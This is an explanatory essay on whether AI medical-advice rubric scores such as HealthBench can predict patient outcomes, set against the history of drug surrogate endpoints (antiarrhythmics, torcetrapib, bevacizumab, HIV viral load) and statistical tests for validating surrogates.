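# Validating rubric scores as surrogates for patient outcomes of medical AI advice

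## What a rubric score is and what a surrogate endpoint is

A rubric score is the weighted share of written criteria that an AI system's answers meet, averaged over a set of test conversations. In medicine, physicians write the criteria, and developers publish the scores to show how well their models answer health questions. A patient outcome is what happens to a patient's health, such as recovery, treatment failure, hospital admission or death. Hospitals choosing an AI system and regulators deciding what it may do care about patient outcomes, but they mostly see rubric scores. They need to know whether patients will do better with advice from a model that scores, for example, ten points higher than another.

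Drug regulators have dealt with a similar question for decades. A trial that counts strokes or deaths can need thousands of patients and several years, so researchers often measure something that changes sooner, such as blood pressure, and infer the effect on strokes from it. They call this measure a surrogate endpoint. Some surrogate endpoints have led to correct conclusions and others to wrong ones, and statisticians have developed methods for telling them apart. Applying those methods to medical AI requires knowing how developers produce the rubric score.

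### How HealthBench turns answers into a score

The best-known medical benchmark of this kind is HealthBench, which Arora and colleagues at OpenAI released in May 2025. It contains 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria, and OpenAI built it with 262 physicians who have practised in 60 countries, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. The conversations simulate exchanges between a model and a layperson or clinician. OpenAI generated some synthetically and took others from sessions in which people probed models for weaknesses, and it favoured difficult conversations. The model under test replies to the user's last message.

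Each HealthBench conversation has its own list of criteria. *ClinConsensus* (2026), which introduces a Chinese benchmark and compares it with HealthBench, reports a median of 11 per conversation. A criterion carries positive points if it describes something a good answer contains and negative points if it describes a fault. According to Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, a public re-implementation in a library that the UK's AI Security Institute helped create, 39% of the criteria concern completeness and 33% concern accuracy. Another 16% concern awareness of context, such as whether the model asks for a missing fact, and the rest concern communication and following instructions.

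Physicians could not check tens of thousands of criteria each time a developer has a new model, so an AI model does it. This grader was GPT-4.1 in OpenAI's original set-up, as HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025) reported. It takes one criterion at a time and returns a verdict of met or not met. If criterion j carries pⱼ points, and mⱼ is 1 when the answer meets it and 0 when it does not, the score of one answer is

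s = Σ mⱼpⱼ ÷ Σ max(pⱼ, 0)

The numerator adds up the points for every criterion the answer meets, including negative points for faults, so a single answer can score below zero. The denominator is the most points an answer could earn. The benchmark score is the mean of s over all conversations, cut off at 0 and 1, and developers usually multiply it by 100.

An invented case shows how a rubric score is calculated. A mother writes that her three-year-old has had a fever since yesterday and is drinking little, and asks whether she can give ibuprofen. The first answer tells her to give one 5 ml spoonful, offer small sips of water often, and go to hospital if the child becomes hard to wake or stops passing urine. The second answer asks for the child's weight before discussing a dose, and recommends frequent small drinks.

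| Criterion | Points | First answer | Second answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names warning signs that call for urgent care | +8 | met | not met |
| Asks the child's weight before advising on a dose | +6 | not met | met |
| Advises small, frequent drinks | +5 | met | met |
| Uses plain language | +3 | met | met |
| States a dose without knowing the weight | −5 | met | not met |
| Recommends aspirin | −7 | not met | not met |
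| Points earned, out of 22 | | 8 + 5 + 3 − 5 = 11 | 6 + 5 + 3 = 14 |
| Score | | 0.50 | 0.64 |

The second answer scores 14 points higher on the usual scale, even though it never tells the mother when to go to hospital. *ClinConsensus* calls this kind of scoring compensatory, because points gained on one criterion make up for points lost on another. The ranking also depends on the weights. If the physicians had weighted the dosing fault at −1 instead of −5, the first answer would have led by 15 points to 14.

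*GAPS* (2025) criticises HealthBench for having people write and weight criteria without a transparent rationale for ranking one above another or a formal link to the hierarchy of medical evidence. *GAPS* presents a rival method that derives criteria from guidelines, so it has a stake in this criticism, but the basic observation seems right. The points record physicians' judgments of how important each item was, not estimates of how much each item changes anyone's health.

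### What a ten-point difference can consist of

Random variation in which conversations are chosen is the smallest concern with a rubric score. When Inspect Evals ran models on 250 HealthBench conversations, the standard error of a score was about 2 points. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so on all 5,000 conversations it would be about half a point. A ten-point gap between two scores would be far too large to attribute to this variation.

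The set-up matters more. OpenAI's paper reported a score of 60 for its model o3. Inspect Evals reported 50.5 for the same model, using its 250 conversations and a cheaper grader, GPT-4o mini. That 9.5-point gap is nearly as large as the difference between model A and model B. The re-run does not isolate the cause of the gap, but it shows that scores from different set-ups are weak evidence of which model is better.

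Length also affects a rubric score, because a longer answer has more chances to meet a positive criterion. OpenAI (2026), in the system card for its model GPT-6 Astra, warns that developers can use long answers to raise scores without improving real-world safety or usability. OpenAI now adjusts scores relative to a 2,000-character answer. On HealthBench it subtracts 2.99 points for each 500 characters above that length, and it adds points for shorter answers. Comparisons across years also need care. At the launch of GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI reported an unadjusted HealthBench score of 67.2 for the model's reasoning version, against 32.0 for the older GPT-4o. A year later, GPT-6 Astra has an unadjusted score of 56.9. Answer length and test set-up are more likely explanations for that drop than worse advice.

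OpenAI says HealthBench is approaching a "noise ceiling" for the best models, presumably a level above which the remaining differences depend more on the criteria and the grader than on the answers. The company recommends a successor, HealthBench Professional (Hicks and colleagues, 2026), which covers clinicians' questions instead of the public's. *InclusionMed* (2026), a paper on a newer set of health benchmarks, describes it as having 525 cases, each with its own physician-written rubric, and a length-adjusted score from 0 to 100. OpenAI made it hard on purpose. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that about a third of the cases come from doctors trying to expose weaknesses in the models, and that the hardest conversations appear 3.5 times as often as they otherwise would.

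GPT-6 Astra scored 64.7 on HealthBench Professional in September 2026, while OpenAI's previous best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 60.5. The benchmark deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters above an allowance of 2,000. GPT-6 Astra's answers averaged 3,185 characters, which lowered its score by 3.5 points from a raw 68.2. After adjustment, it scored 58.3 on the original HealthBench and 36.6 on HealthBench Hard, a subset of 1,000 difficult conversations. OpenAI revised its first published figures for the model because the evaluation had been misconfigured.

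In the launch results for HealthBench Professional, GPT-5.4 scored 48.1 by itself and 59.0 inside ChatGPT for Clinicians, OpenAI's product for doctors, so the product added about eleven points. The Decoder reported that physicians with unlimited time and internet access scored 43.7. On the original HealthBench, physicians writing without AI scored 13. That score reflects how many criteria their typed replies met, and doctors do most of their work in other ways, so it gives patients little reason to avoid physicians.

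### The evidence that OpenAI offers

One of OpenAI's principles for HealthBench was that scores should reflect real-world impact. According to Fierce Healthcare, the company explained this as going beyond exam questions to realistic scenarios and workflows. The evidence in the HealthBench paper is about whether the AI grader agrees with physicians, which is a narrower question. Physicians judged whether particular answers met particular criteria, and the grader then judged the same pairs of answers and criteria, of which there are more than 60,000.

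The measure of agreement is macro F1. For the verdict "met", F1 is the harmonic mean of two proportions: the share of the grader's "met" verdicts that the physicians also gave, and the share of the physicians' "met" verdicts that the grader also gave. Macro F1 averages this with the F1 for "not met", so a grader cannot score well by always giving the more common verdict. If physicians found two thirds of criteria met, a grader that always answered "met" would agree with them 67% of the time but have a macro F1 of only 0.40. Inspect Evals tested three inexpensive graders this way and found no statistically significant difference between them.

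Such agreement supports the claim that physicians applying the same criteria would have produced the same score. It would be just as high if the rubric used the wrong criteria. *When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that clinically relevant errors often leave rubric scores unchanged. The HealthBench paper has no data on patient outcomes.

OpenAI's later publications do not fill the gap either. *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that more than 230 million people ask ChatGPT about health each week. As evidence of progress, it offers rubric scores, a comparison in which physicians rated the model's answers above those of other physicians across 3,500 reviewed responses, and a 71% fall over two months in the rate of health answers that automated monitors flagged for possible factual errors. All of this evidence concerns the text of the answers. In the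 GPT-6 Astra system card, OpenAI claims that gains on HealthBench Professional have predicted gains on its other held-out evaluations much better than gains on older HealthBench variants have. This is the right form of argument for a surrogate, since it claims that gains on one measure predict gains on another, but the predicted gains are on other evaluations of the model rather than in patient outcomes.

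### Biomarkers, surrogate endpoints and blood pressure

BEST, a joint glossary kept by the US Food and Drug Administration and the National Institutes of Health, distinguishes biomarkers from surrogate endpoints. A biomarker is a measured characteristic that indicates a normal bodily process, a disease process or a response to treatment, such as blood pressure or the size of a tumour on a scan. A surrogate endpoint is a measure that researchers use in a trial in place of a patient outcome, because they expect a treatment's effect on the measure to predict its effect on the outcome. Many biomarkers that doctors use for diagnosis or monitoring have not been shown to be suitable as surrogate endpoints.

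Blood pressure is both a useful warning sign and a surrogate endpoint for stroke. People with high blood pressure have more strokes, but that alone would not justify approving a drug because it lowers blood pressure, since high pressure might merely accompany whatever causes the strokes. Trials across several classes of drug provided the justification by measuring both blood pressure and strokes, and finding that patients whose treatment lowered their pressure had fewer strokes. Regulators now approve new blood pressure drugs based on blood pressure readings, without requiring each manufacturer to count strokes first.

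A rubric score could be a surrogate endpoint, since the definition doesn't require a measurement of the patient's body. Instead of comparing a drug with a placebo, a study would use a model contrast, which compares two conditions that differ in the AI used, such as a new model and an old one, or AI and no AI. The effect on the surrogate is the difference in rubric score, and the effect on the outcome is the difference in a measure such as hospital admissions. A hospital needs the difference in score to predict the difference in admissions, and a tendency for good answers and healthy patients to occur together is not enough to show this.

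### From the score to the patient

Between the two differences lies a chain:

rubric score → quality of the advice → what the user does → care received → health

Suppose developers improve a model until it reliably asks for a child's weight, and its score rises. The conversation with the mother of the feverish child may still differ from the test, because she describes the problem in her own words and leaves things out. If she does get better advice, she may follow it, ignore it or stop reading halfway. If she goes to a clinic, the care depends on whether it is open and what the doctor decides. Most feverish children recover whatever anyone does, so even advice that changes the care may not change the outcome.

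Losses along the chain multiply. Suppose a new model gives better advice in 10 of every 100 conversations, half of those users act on it, care changes for half of them, and the change improves the health of one in five. Then 10 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5 patients are helped per 100 conversations, or one in every 200. These numbers are made up. The true ones could be larger, and the effect at some link could be negative if the new model's answers lead people to delay care they need.

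The third link is different when the user is a clinician, because a clinician has knowledge to add and can overrule the model. HealthBench provides a little evidence on this. According to figures Inspect Evals took from the paper, physicians who could draw on OpenAI's April 2025 models wrote answers that scored 48, while the models alone scored 49, so the physicians added about nothing that the rubrics could measure.

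Researchers can place a study's endpoint anywhere along the chain from AI advice to patient outcome. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (McKinney, Vu and colleagues, 2026) describes this choice as a balance between measures that are easier to attribute to the model and measures with more clinical meaning, such as mortality, that many other factors also affect. A rubric score is an extreme case of a measure that is easy to attribute to the model.

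In a drug trial, researchers measure blood pressure in the same people whose strokes they count. A rubric score comes from grading test conversations that the patients whose outcomes matter took no part in, and better criteria would not change this. No patient has a benchmark score to compare with their outcome, so a validation study has to compare something else. OpenAI also chose the test conversations for difficulty, not as a sample of what patients ask, so a model could gain its ten points on rare, hard cases and give the same advice as before to nearly everyone who uses it.

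## Drug surrogates that failed, drug surrogates that worked, and why

Drug researchers have tested many surrogate endpoints against patient outcomes. Even the markers that failed had more evidence behind them than rubric scores have today, because they were measured in patients and correlated with their survival. *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials* (Fleming and DeMets, 1996) gives the standard account of why such a correlation is not enough to make a marker a valid surrogate.

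### Four ways for a surrogate to fail

Fleming and DeMets drew their argument as arrows between a disease, a treatment, a marker and an outcome. A simple equation captures most of it:

effect on outcome = b × effect on marker + d

Here b is how much a change in the marker improves health, and d is the treatment's total effect on the outcome by other routes. A marker is a safe substitute when researchers have a good estimate of b and good reason to think d is small.

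| Way of failing | In the equation | Analogy in medical advice |
|---|---|---|
| The marker is not on the causal path | b is zero | A rubric awards points for citing guidelines, which careful answers often do, but the citation does nothing for the patient. |
| The treatment affects only one of several paths | b is smaller than comparisons between patients suggest | A model gives better ibuprofen doses, while the health of feverish children depends mostly on whether parents notice dehydration. |
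| The marker misses the path the treatment acts on | The marker hardly moves, and the benefit is in d | A model persuades more patients to keep a follow-up appointment, which no criterion mentions. |
| The treatment has effects of its own outside the disease process | d is harmful | A model's fuller answers meet more criteria but also reassure some patients who need a doctor. |

When a disease harms people in several ways, patients with a worse marker reading tend to be harmed more in the other ways too. Comparing them with patients who have better readings therefore exaggerates how much changing the marker alone would help.

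Fleming and DeMets thought that when a surrogate failed, the drug's unintended effects were usually the most plausible explanation. They sorted about a dozen treatments by likely cause of failure, but labelled the result speculation. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis*, a paper on cancer trials, calls such biological explanations unnecessary. A marker can correlate with survival across patients and still fail as a surrogate because some unmeasured trait affects both, or because doctors change a patient's treatment after seeing the marker. The trials below show clearly that particular surrogates failed, but the reasons are less certain.

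### Antiarrhythmic drugs

After a heart attack, many people have extra beats that start in the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers. Doctors in the 1980s knew that patients with these arrhythmias had an almost fourfold higher risk of cardiac death. Three new drugs, encainide, flecainide and moricizine, suppressed the extra beats. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved them for patients whose arrhythmias were life-threatening or caused severe symptoms, but doctors prescribed them much more widely. According to Fleming and DeMets, more than 200,000 Americans a year eventually took them, although no trial had tested whether they prevented deaths.

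The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether drugs that suppress extra heartbeats also reduce deaths. Its investigators first tried the drugs on 2,309 patients who had few or no symptoms. They then randomised only the 1,727 whose extra beats the drugs had suppressed, so everyone in the comparison had already shown the desired effect on the surrogate. The trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) gives the deaths after an average of ten months as 56 of 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide and 22 of 725 taking placebo. The investigators stopped that part of the trial. The final count in NEJM Journal Watch was 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo, or about one extra death for every 21 people treated.

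Most of the extra deaths came from arrhythmia, the problem the drugs were supposed to prevent. This makes CAST the clearest case of a drug with harmful effects of its own, though the investigators could not establish how the drugs caused the harm. The drugs did suppress the extra beats, and the beats were measured correctly, so a larger or more careful trial of the surrogate would have led to the same wrong conclusion.

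### Denser bones and more haemoglobin

A treatment can change a marker without improving what the marker is supposed to indicate. Bone density is a useful marker because dense bones are usually strong. Sodium fluoride stimulates bone formation, and in a four-year trial of 202 postmenopausal women with osteoporosis, it raised the density of the lower spine by 35%. But the women taking it had more new spinal fractures than the placebo group (163 against 136) and three times as many fractures elsewhere (72 against 24). The researchers concluded that fluoride had also made the women's bones more brittle.

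Haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, has failed as a surrogate in two diseases. People with chronic kidney disease often have too little of it, and those with the lowest levels tend to die sooner. Epoetin, a copy of the hormone that stimulates red blood cell production, reliably raises haemoglobin. In the CHOIR trial, published in 2006, doctors treated 1,432 kidney patients with epoetin, aiming for either 13.5 or 11.3 grams per decilitre. In the group with the higher target, 125 patients died, had a heart attack or stroke, or went into hospital with heart failure, against 97 in the other group, a 34% higher hazard. The higher target may have thickened the blood, or the larger doses of epoetin may have done harm directly, and doctors could not have detected either effect from a haemoglobin reading.

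Voxelotor, a drug for sickle-cell disease, makes haemoglobin hold oxygen more tightly, which keeps red cells from deforming and breaking up. In 2019 the FDA gave it accelerated approval, a provisional approval that can rest on a surrogate while the company runs further trials. In the trial behind that decision, haemoglobin rose by more than one gram per decilitre in 51% of patients on the approved dose and 7% on placebo. Pfizer withdrew the drug worldwide in September 2024 because later data showed more painful crises and more deaths among patients taking it. The cause is unsettled, but some haematologists had worried from the start that the drug would also make haemoglobin release less oxygen to the tissues, so a higher haemoglobin level might not mean better oxygen supply.

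### HDL cholesterol and torcetrapib

HDL and LDL are particles that carry cholesterol in the blood. Heart attacks are less common in people with more HDL cholesterol and more common in people with more LDL cholesterol. Torcetrapib blocks CETP, a protein that moves cholesterol from HDL to LDL, so it raises HDL cholesterol and lowers LDL cholesterol.

Barter, Caulfield and colleagues (2007), in *Effects of Torcetrapib in Patients at High Risk for Coronary Events*, gave 15,067 people either torcetrapib plus a statin (a standard cholesterol-lowering drug) or the statin alone. After a year on torcetrapib, patients' HDL cholesterol had risen by 72.1% and their LDL cholesterol had fallen by 24.9%. But patients on torcetrapib had a 25% higher hazard of a major cardiovascular event and a 58% higher hazard of death than those on the statin alone, and the trial ended early.

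Researchers disagree about the reason. *Obicetrapib*, a review of a newer drug of the same type, cites side effects specific to the torcetrapib molecule. Torcetrapib raised systolic blood pressure by 5.4 mm Hg and also raised levels of aldosterone, a hormone that makes the body retain salt. But higher blood pressure cannot be the only reason, because patients whose pressure rose more had lower mortality than those whose pressure rose less, according to the American College of Cardiology's summary, *ILLUMINATE Presented at AHA 2007* (2010).

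Another explanation is that HDL cholesterol is not protective by itself. *High-Density Lipoprotein* argues that if the changes in cholesterol had brought the expected benefits, a side effect would have had to be implausibly large to cause extra deaths overall. Dalcetrapib, another drug that blocks CETP, provides better evidence because it did not raise blood pressure. *Structure-based mechanism and inhibition of cholesteryl ester transfer protein* reports that it raised HDL cholesterol by about 31 to 40%, compared with 4 to 11% on placebo, but did not reduce cardiovascular events.

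The two explanations can both be true. The dalcetrapib result suggests that raising HDL cholesterol does little or nothing, so b is near zero. Torcetrapib's extra deaths suggest that the drug also did some harm, so d was negative.

### Tumours that grow more slowly

Cancer trials often measure progression-free survival, the time until a patient's cancer grows or the patient dies. The E2100 trial tested bevacizumab, which blocks the growth of blood vessels that feed tumours, in 722 patients with metastatic breast cancer. Patients took the chemotherapy drug paclitaxel with or without bevacizumab. Adding bevacizumab lengthened median progression-free survival from 5.9 to 11.8 months, but median overall survival was 26.7 months with it and 25.2 without, a difference that chance could explain. The FDA gave the drug accelerated approval for breast cancer in 2008. Later trials found smaller delays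 in tumour growth and still no clear gain in survival, and the agency revoked that approval in 2011.

Bevacizumab may have affected only one of several paths, slowing tumours that depended on new blood vessels while the cancer continued to grow in other ways. Quite different treatments have had similar results. Gonzalez, Swersky and Salem (2026), in *Survival and Surrogate Biomarkers in Interventional Oncology Trials*, describe a trial comparing radiation with chemotherapy, each delivered through the blood supply of liver tumours. Radiation held the cancer back for a median of 26 months and chemotherapy for 6.8 months, but the patients who got radiation did not live longer. The trial was small and took place at a single centre, so it could have missed a modest benefit. Sample size is a less likely explanation in a meta-analysis of almost 1,400 colorectal cancer patients that Fleming and DeMets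 cite. Tumours shrank substantially in 23% of patients given leucovorin with fluorouracil and 11% of those given fluorouracil alone, with almost no difference in survival.

A surrogate can also fail because of how researchers measured it, which the four causal explanations do not cover. Everolimus, another breast cancer drug, lengthened progression-free survival by 6.5 months in one trial without improving overall survival. *Surrogate endpoints in oncology* suggests that patients who left the trial early may have distorted the 6.5-month figure. If side effects cause the frailest patients to leave and the analysis stops counting them at that point, the patients who remain make the drug look better than it is.

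### Lipoprotein(a), a failure from November 2026

The newest surrogate to fail is lipoprotein(a), an LDL-like particle whose level depends largely on a person's genes. People who inherit high levels have more heart disease, which is better evidence of causation than an ordinary correlation because an unhealthy lifestyle doesn't determine which genes a person inherits. In a trial of more than 8,300 people with cardiovascular disease in 42 countries, the drug pelacarsen reduced lipoprotein(a) by an average of 78%, according to the American Heart Association's *Lp(a) HORIZON trial* (2026). It did not change the time to a heart attack, stroke, urgent artery procedure or cardiovascular death.

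Kausik Ray, a public health professor at Imperial College London who has led several large cholesterol trials, still considers lipoprotein(a) a cause of heart disease. In an interview (Campbell, 2026, *Lp(a)HORIZON, Oral PCSK9s, and 2027 Lipid Trials*), he suggested that lowering it might help only when other risk factors are uncontrolled, or only after longer treatment. The patients in the trial already had heart disease, and doctors had treated their other risks. If Ray is right, b varies with the patient and the care they already receive, so researchers could not have predicted the trial's result just from knowing that the marker was causal.

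### Benefits that the marker missed

Surrogates can also lead researchers to abandon a treatment that works. Children with chronic granulomatous disease have white blood cells that engulf bacteria but cannot kill them, so the children get repeated and sometimes fatal infections. Researchers hoped interferon gamma would enable the cells to kill bacteria. They first planned a trial so short that it could measure only two laboratory markers, the cells' superoxide output and their ability to kill bacteria. Before the trial began, they redesigned it to count serious infections as well. Interferon gamma cut the rate of serious infections by 70% but had no detectable effect on either marker. If the researchers had kept the original design, they would probably have concluded that the drug didn't work.

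Checkpoint inhibitors, which help the immune system attack tumours, pose a milder version of this problem. *When Can Intermediate Outcomes Be Used as Surrogate Outcomes?* (DeMets, Psaty and Fleming, 2020) discusses an analysis of 24 randomised trials of these drugs. The correlation between the effect on progression-free survival and the effect on overall survival was 0.42 (confidence interval 0.04 to 0.81). For tumour shrinkage, it was 0.57. DeMets and colleagues think these measures miss benefits that appear later, and they warn against assuming that a surrogate's record with chemotherapy applies to drugs that work differently.

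### How HIV viral load earned trust

HIV destroys CD4 cells, a type of white blood cell, and people with fewer of them are closer to developing AIDS. Early trials of HIV drugs therefore used the CD4 count as a surrogate. Fleming and DeMets report how it performed in 16 major trials:

| | CD4 count significantly better | CD4 count not significantly better |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment reduced AIDS or death | 7 | 1 |
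| Treatment did not reduce AIDS or death | 6 | 2 |

The CD4 result agreed with the clinical result in nine of the 16 trials, little better than chance. The Concorde trial shows how the two could differ. It compared immediate with delayed zidovudine, the first HIV drug, in 1,749 infected people without symptoms. Over three years, immediate treatment kept CD4 counts about 30 to 35 cells per cubic millimetre higher. But 175 people in the immediate group had disease progression or died, compared with 171 in the delayed group. Deaths alone numbered 95 in the immediate group and 76 in the delayed group.

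Viral load, the amount of the virus's genetic material in the blood, is closer to the cause of the disease, but in 1996 the statisticians Fleming and DeMets still doubted that it was a reliable surrogate. The new protease inhibitors had large but short-lived effects on viral load, and Fleming and DeMets thought that relying on it might lead researchers to overestimate the clinical benefit.

Combinations of three drugs then kept the virus down for much longer, and trials measured both viral load and illness. In one trial, ACTG 320, 1,156 patients took two older drugs with or without the protease inhibitor indinavir. Adding indinavir lowered viral load much further, and 6% of the patients who took it developed AIDS or died, compared with 11% of those who didn't. The FDA pooled data from several trials and found that patients whose viral load fell further and stayed down longer had a lower risk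 of disease progression. By the end of the 1990s, it was granting full approvals based on sustained viral suppression.

Regulators came to trust a lasting fall in viral load as evidence of benefit from drugs that stop HIV from copying itself. A brief fall would not have the same support, and viral load does not show whether a drug damages the liver. How a drug changes a surrogate also matters. Interleukin-2 raises the CD4 count without attacking the virus, and in two large trials published in 2009 it did not prevent illness or death.

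### Blood pressure, LDL cholesterol and particular kinds of drug

Blood pressure first became trusted as a surrogate through trials of diuretics, drugs that make the body excrete salt and water. In a large early trial, a treatment programme that began with diuretics reduced deaths from all causes by 17% among people with mildly raised blood pressure. A later trial of low-dose diuretics in older people confirmed the benefits. By the mid-1990s, two newer drug classes, ACE inhibitors and calcium channel blockers, made up nearly half of treatment, mainly because they lowered blood pressure and seemed to have milder side effects. Fleming and DeMets objected that no completed randomised trial had shown that either class prevented heart attacks or strokes in people with high blood pressure but no existing heart disease.

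The ALLHAT trial, which began in 1994, tested this. A calcium channel blocker and an ACE inhibitor prevented heart attacks about as well as a diuretic, though patients on the diuretic had less heart failure. The investigators stopped the arm testing doxazosin, a drug from a fourth class, in 2000 because patients taking it developed heart failure at twice the rate of those on the diuretic. Systolic pressure differed between these two groups by only 2 or 3 mm Hg, which could hardly explain a doubling. Fleming and DeMets had been too suspicious of calcium channel blockers, but the doxazosin result shows that they were right to ask for trials of each class.

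Early trials gave poor support for LDL cholesterol as a surrogate. Fleming and DeMets cite a meta-analysis of 50 trials of diets, hormones and early drugs that lowered total cholesterol by an average of 10%. Deaths from coronary heart disease fell by 9%, but deaths from other causes rose by 24%, and total mortality rose by 1%. Later, in a Scandinavian trial, the statin simvastatin lowered cholesterol by 25% and total mortality by 30%.

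Ray told Campbell that drugs that lower LDL by five different pathways have all reduced cardiovascular events. This is stronger evidence for LDL than one successful drug would be, because a single drug's benefit might come from some other property, and drugs that work in five different ways are unlikely to share the same helpful side effect. The benefit also grows with the size of the reduction. By Ray's rule, the risk of events falls by 22% for each 38 mg/dL reduction in LDL. For a patient who starts at 95 mg/dL, a drug that lowers LDL by 56% removes about 53 mg/dL, or 1.4 times 38. The predicted risk is then 0.78 to the power 1.4, or about 0.71 times the original risk, which is 29% lower.

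The FDA relied on such reasoning in July 2026 when it approved enlicitide, a pill that blocks PCSK9, a protein that keeps the liver from clearing LDL. The evidence was that enlicitide had lowered LDL cholesterol by 55.8% in one trial and 59% in another, as Steinzor (2026) reports in *Enlicitide LDL-C Lowering Holds Across Risk Levels Up to 2 Years*. No trial had yet shown that enlicitide prevents heart attacks, though injected antibodies against PCSK9 do. More support came in November from inclisiran, a third kind of PCSK9 drug that regulators had also approved for lowering LDL. It significantly reduced cardiovascular events among 16,124 patients, according to HCPLive's *Inclisiran Reduces Cardiovascular Events in ORION-4 Outcomes Trial* (2026). The size of the reduction is not yet public, so nobody outside the trial can check it against Ray's rule.

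Even this record does not extend to every drug that lowers LDL. Torcetrapib lowered it by a quarter, but more patients died. Hormone therapy with oestrogen and progestin also lowers cholesterol, but in a placebo-controlled trial it increased cardiac events in postmenopausal women. DeMets and colleagues conclude that researchers validate a surrogate for a specific drug or class of drugs, and that the result may not apply even to another drug in the same class. It is unclear what would count as a class of AI models. A new model may share its predecessor's name and purpose but give advice that differs in ways its developer neither intended nor measured.

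### How often surrogates have paid off

Famous failures could give too gloomy an impression, so systematic counts are more useful. Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (2024), in *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval*, looked at 46 cancer approvals that the FDA granted between 2013 and 2017, mostly on the basis of surrogates. Although the FDA had judged these surrogates reasonably likely to predict a benefit, confirmatory trials had shown longer survival or better quality of life for only 20 of the 46 (43%) after more than five years of follow-up. The other 57% were not necessarily useless, because some trials were unfinished, and in others patients in the comparison group could switch to the new drug when their cancer grew, which hides a gain in survival.

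Published validation is also patchy. Gonzalez and colleagues cite an estimate that 23% of cancer surrogates have a strong trial-level association with overall survival, meaning that treatment effects on the surrogate explain at least 85% of the variation between trials in treatment effects on survival. Outside cancer, Wallach, Yoon and colleagues searched for meta-analyses of 37 markers that the FDA lists as acceptable for approving drugs and found none for 22 of them, or 59% (*Associations Between Surrogate Markers and Clinical Outcomes for Nononcologic Chronic Disease Treatments*, 2024).

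Researchers often use surrogates without discussing whether they are valid. *Why clinical trial outcomes fail to translate into benefits for patients* cites a review of 626 randomised trials in which 17% had a surrogate as their main outcome, and only a third of those discussed its validity. The 17% may be low. Manyara, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, put the share of trials that rely on surrogates at 20% to 78%, depending on the disease and how a surrogate is defined.

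## Testing a surrogate within one trial

A trial that measures both a surrogate and the patient outcome can give some evidence of whether the surrogate can replace the outcome. The usual tests involve the treatment Z, the surrogate S and the patient outcome T. A model contrast randomly assigns patients to get advice from the old model (Z = 0) or the new one (Z = 1). T might be a measure of health a month later, with higher values for better health. Patients have no benchmark scores, so S here is the score that a patient's own conversation gets when researchers grade it against written criteria.

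### Prentice's criteria

Most later work starts from a definition by the biostatistician Ross Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*. He accepted S as a surrogate for T only if a test of whether the treatment affects S is also a valid test of whether it affects T. Buyse and Molenberghs (1998), in *Criteria for the Validation of Surrogate Endpoints in Randomized Experiments*, list four criteria for checking this, where f(T | Z) means the distribution of T among patients with a given treatment:

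1. The treatment affects the surrogate: f(S | Z) ≠ f(S).
2. The treatment affects the outcome: f(T | Z) ≠ f(T).
3. The surrogate goes with the outcome: f(T | S) ≠ f(T).
4. Among patients with the same value of S, no effect of the treatment on T remains: f(T | S, Z) = f(T | S).

The requirement that no effect remains is the most important and the hardest to check. How patients fare under a treatment depends on how many of them have each score and on how healthy patients with that score are:

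f(T | Z) = Σ f(T | S, Z) × f(S | Z), summed over the values of S

If no effect remains, Z drops out of the first factor, so the new model can change health only by changing scores.

A strong correlation between S and T meets only criterion 3, so a new model could also affect health in ways that the score does not capture.

A treatment can also affect S without affecting T, even when S captures everything the treatment does. Buyse and Molenberghs made up a trial with 500 patients in each group and a surrogate that can be 0, 1 or 2. The treated group has 200 fewer patients at 1, 100 more at 0 and 100 more at 2. The gains and losses cancel, so 56% of patients in each group have the outcome. Prentice excluded such cases from his criteria and thought this would usually be harmless. The exclusion may be less safe for AI advice, since a new model can easily improve some answers and worsen others.

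### Why a non-significant test proves little

One way to check for a remaining effect is to compare the treatments among patients with similar values of S and test the difference. A significant difference is evidence against the surrogate. But Freedman, Graubard and Schatzkin (1992) explained in *Statistical Validation of Intermediate Endpoints for Chronic Diseases* that a non-significant difference may only mean that the trial was too small.

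Buyse and Molenberghs illustrate the problem with a trial in 190 people with macular degeneration, a disease that gradually destroys sight. The trial tested interferon alfa, which turned out to be harmful. The outcome was losing at least three lines on an eye chart after one year, and the candidate surrogate was losing at least two lines after six months.

| | Placebo | Interferon |
|---|---|---|
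| Lost two lines at six months (S) | 38 of 103 (37%) | 47 of 87 (54%) |
| Lost three lines at one year (T) | 39 of 103 (38%) | 47 of 87 (54%) |
| T among patients without S | 9 of 65 (14%) | 9 of 40 (23%) |
| T among patients with S | 30 of 38 (79%) | 38 of 47 (81%) |

Patients who had lost two lines at six months had 19 times the odds of losing three lines at one year, and the drug's effects on S and T were almost the same size. The test for a remaining effect gives p = 0.34, so the surrogate passes this test.

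But after adjustment for S, the odds of losing three lines were still 1.44 times as high on interferon, compared with 1.93 times before adjustment. The 95% confidence interval implied by these figures for the adjusted odds ratio runs from about 0.7 to 3.0, so the trial is compatible both with no remaining effect and with one as large as the unadjusted effect. With ten times as many patients in the same proportions, the remaining difference would have been clearly significant and the surrogate would have failed. The test is a poor way to validate a surrogate because small trials pass it more easily than large ones.

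### The proportion of the effect explained

Freedman and colleagues proposed estimating how much of the treatment's effect the surrogate accounts for:

proportion explained = 1 − (effect of Z on T adjusted for S ÷ unadjusted effect of Z on T)

The proportion is 1 if adjusting for S removes the whole effect and 0 if adjustment changes nothing. They suggested accepting a surrogate only when the lower end of the 95% confidence interval is above a threshold such as 0.5 or 0.75. This improves on the significance test by putting the burden of proof on whoever proposes the surrogate.

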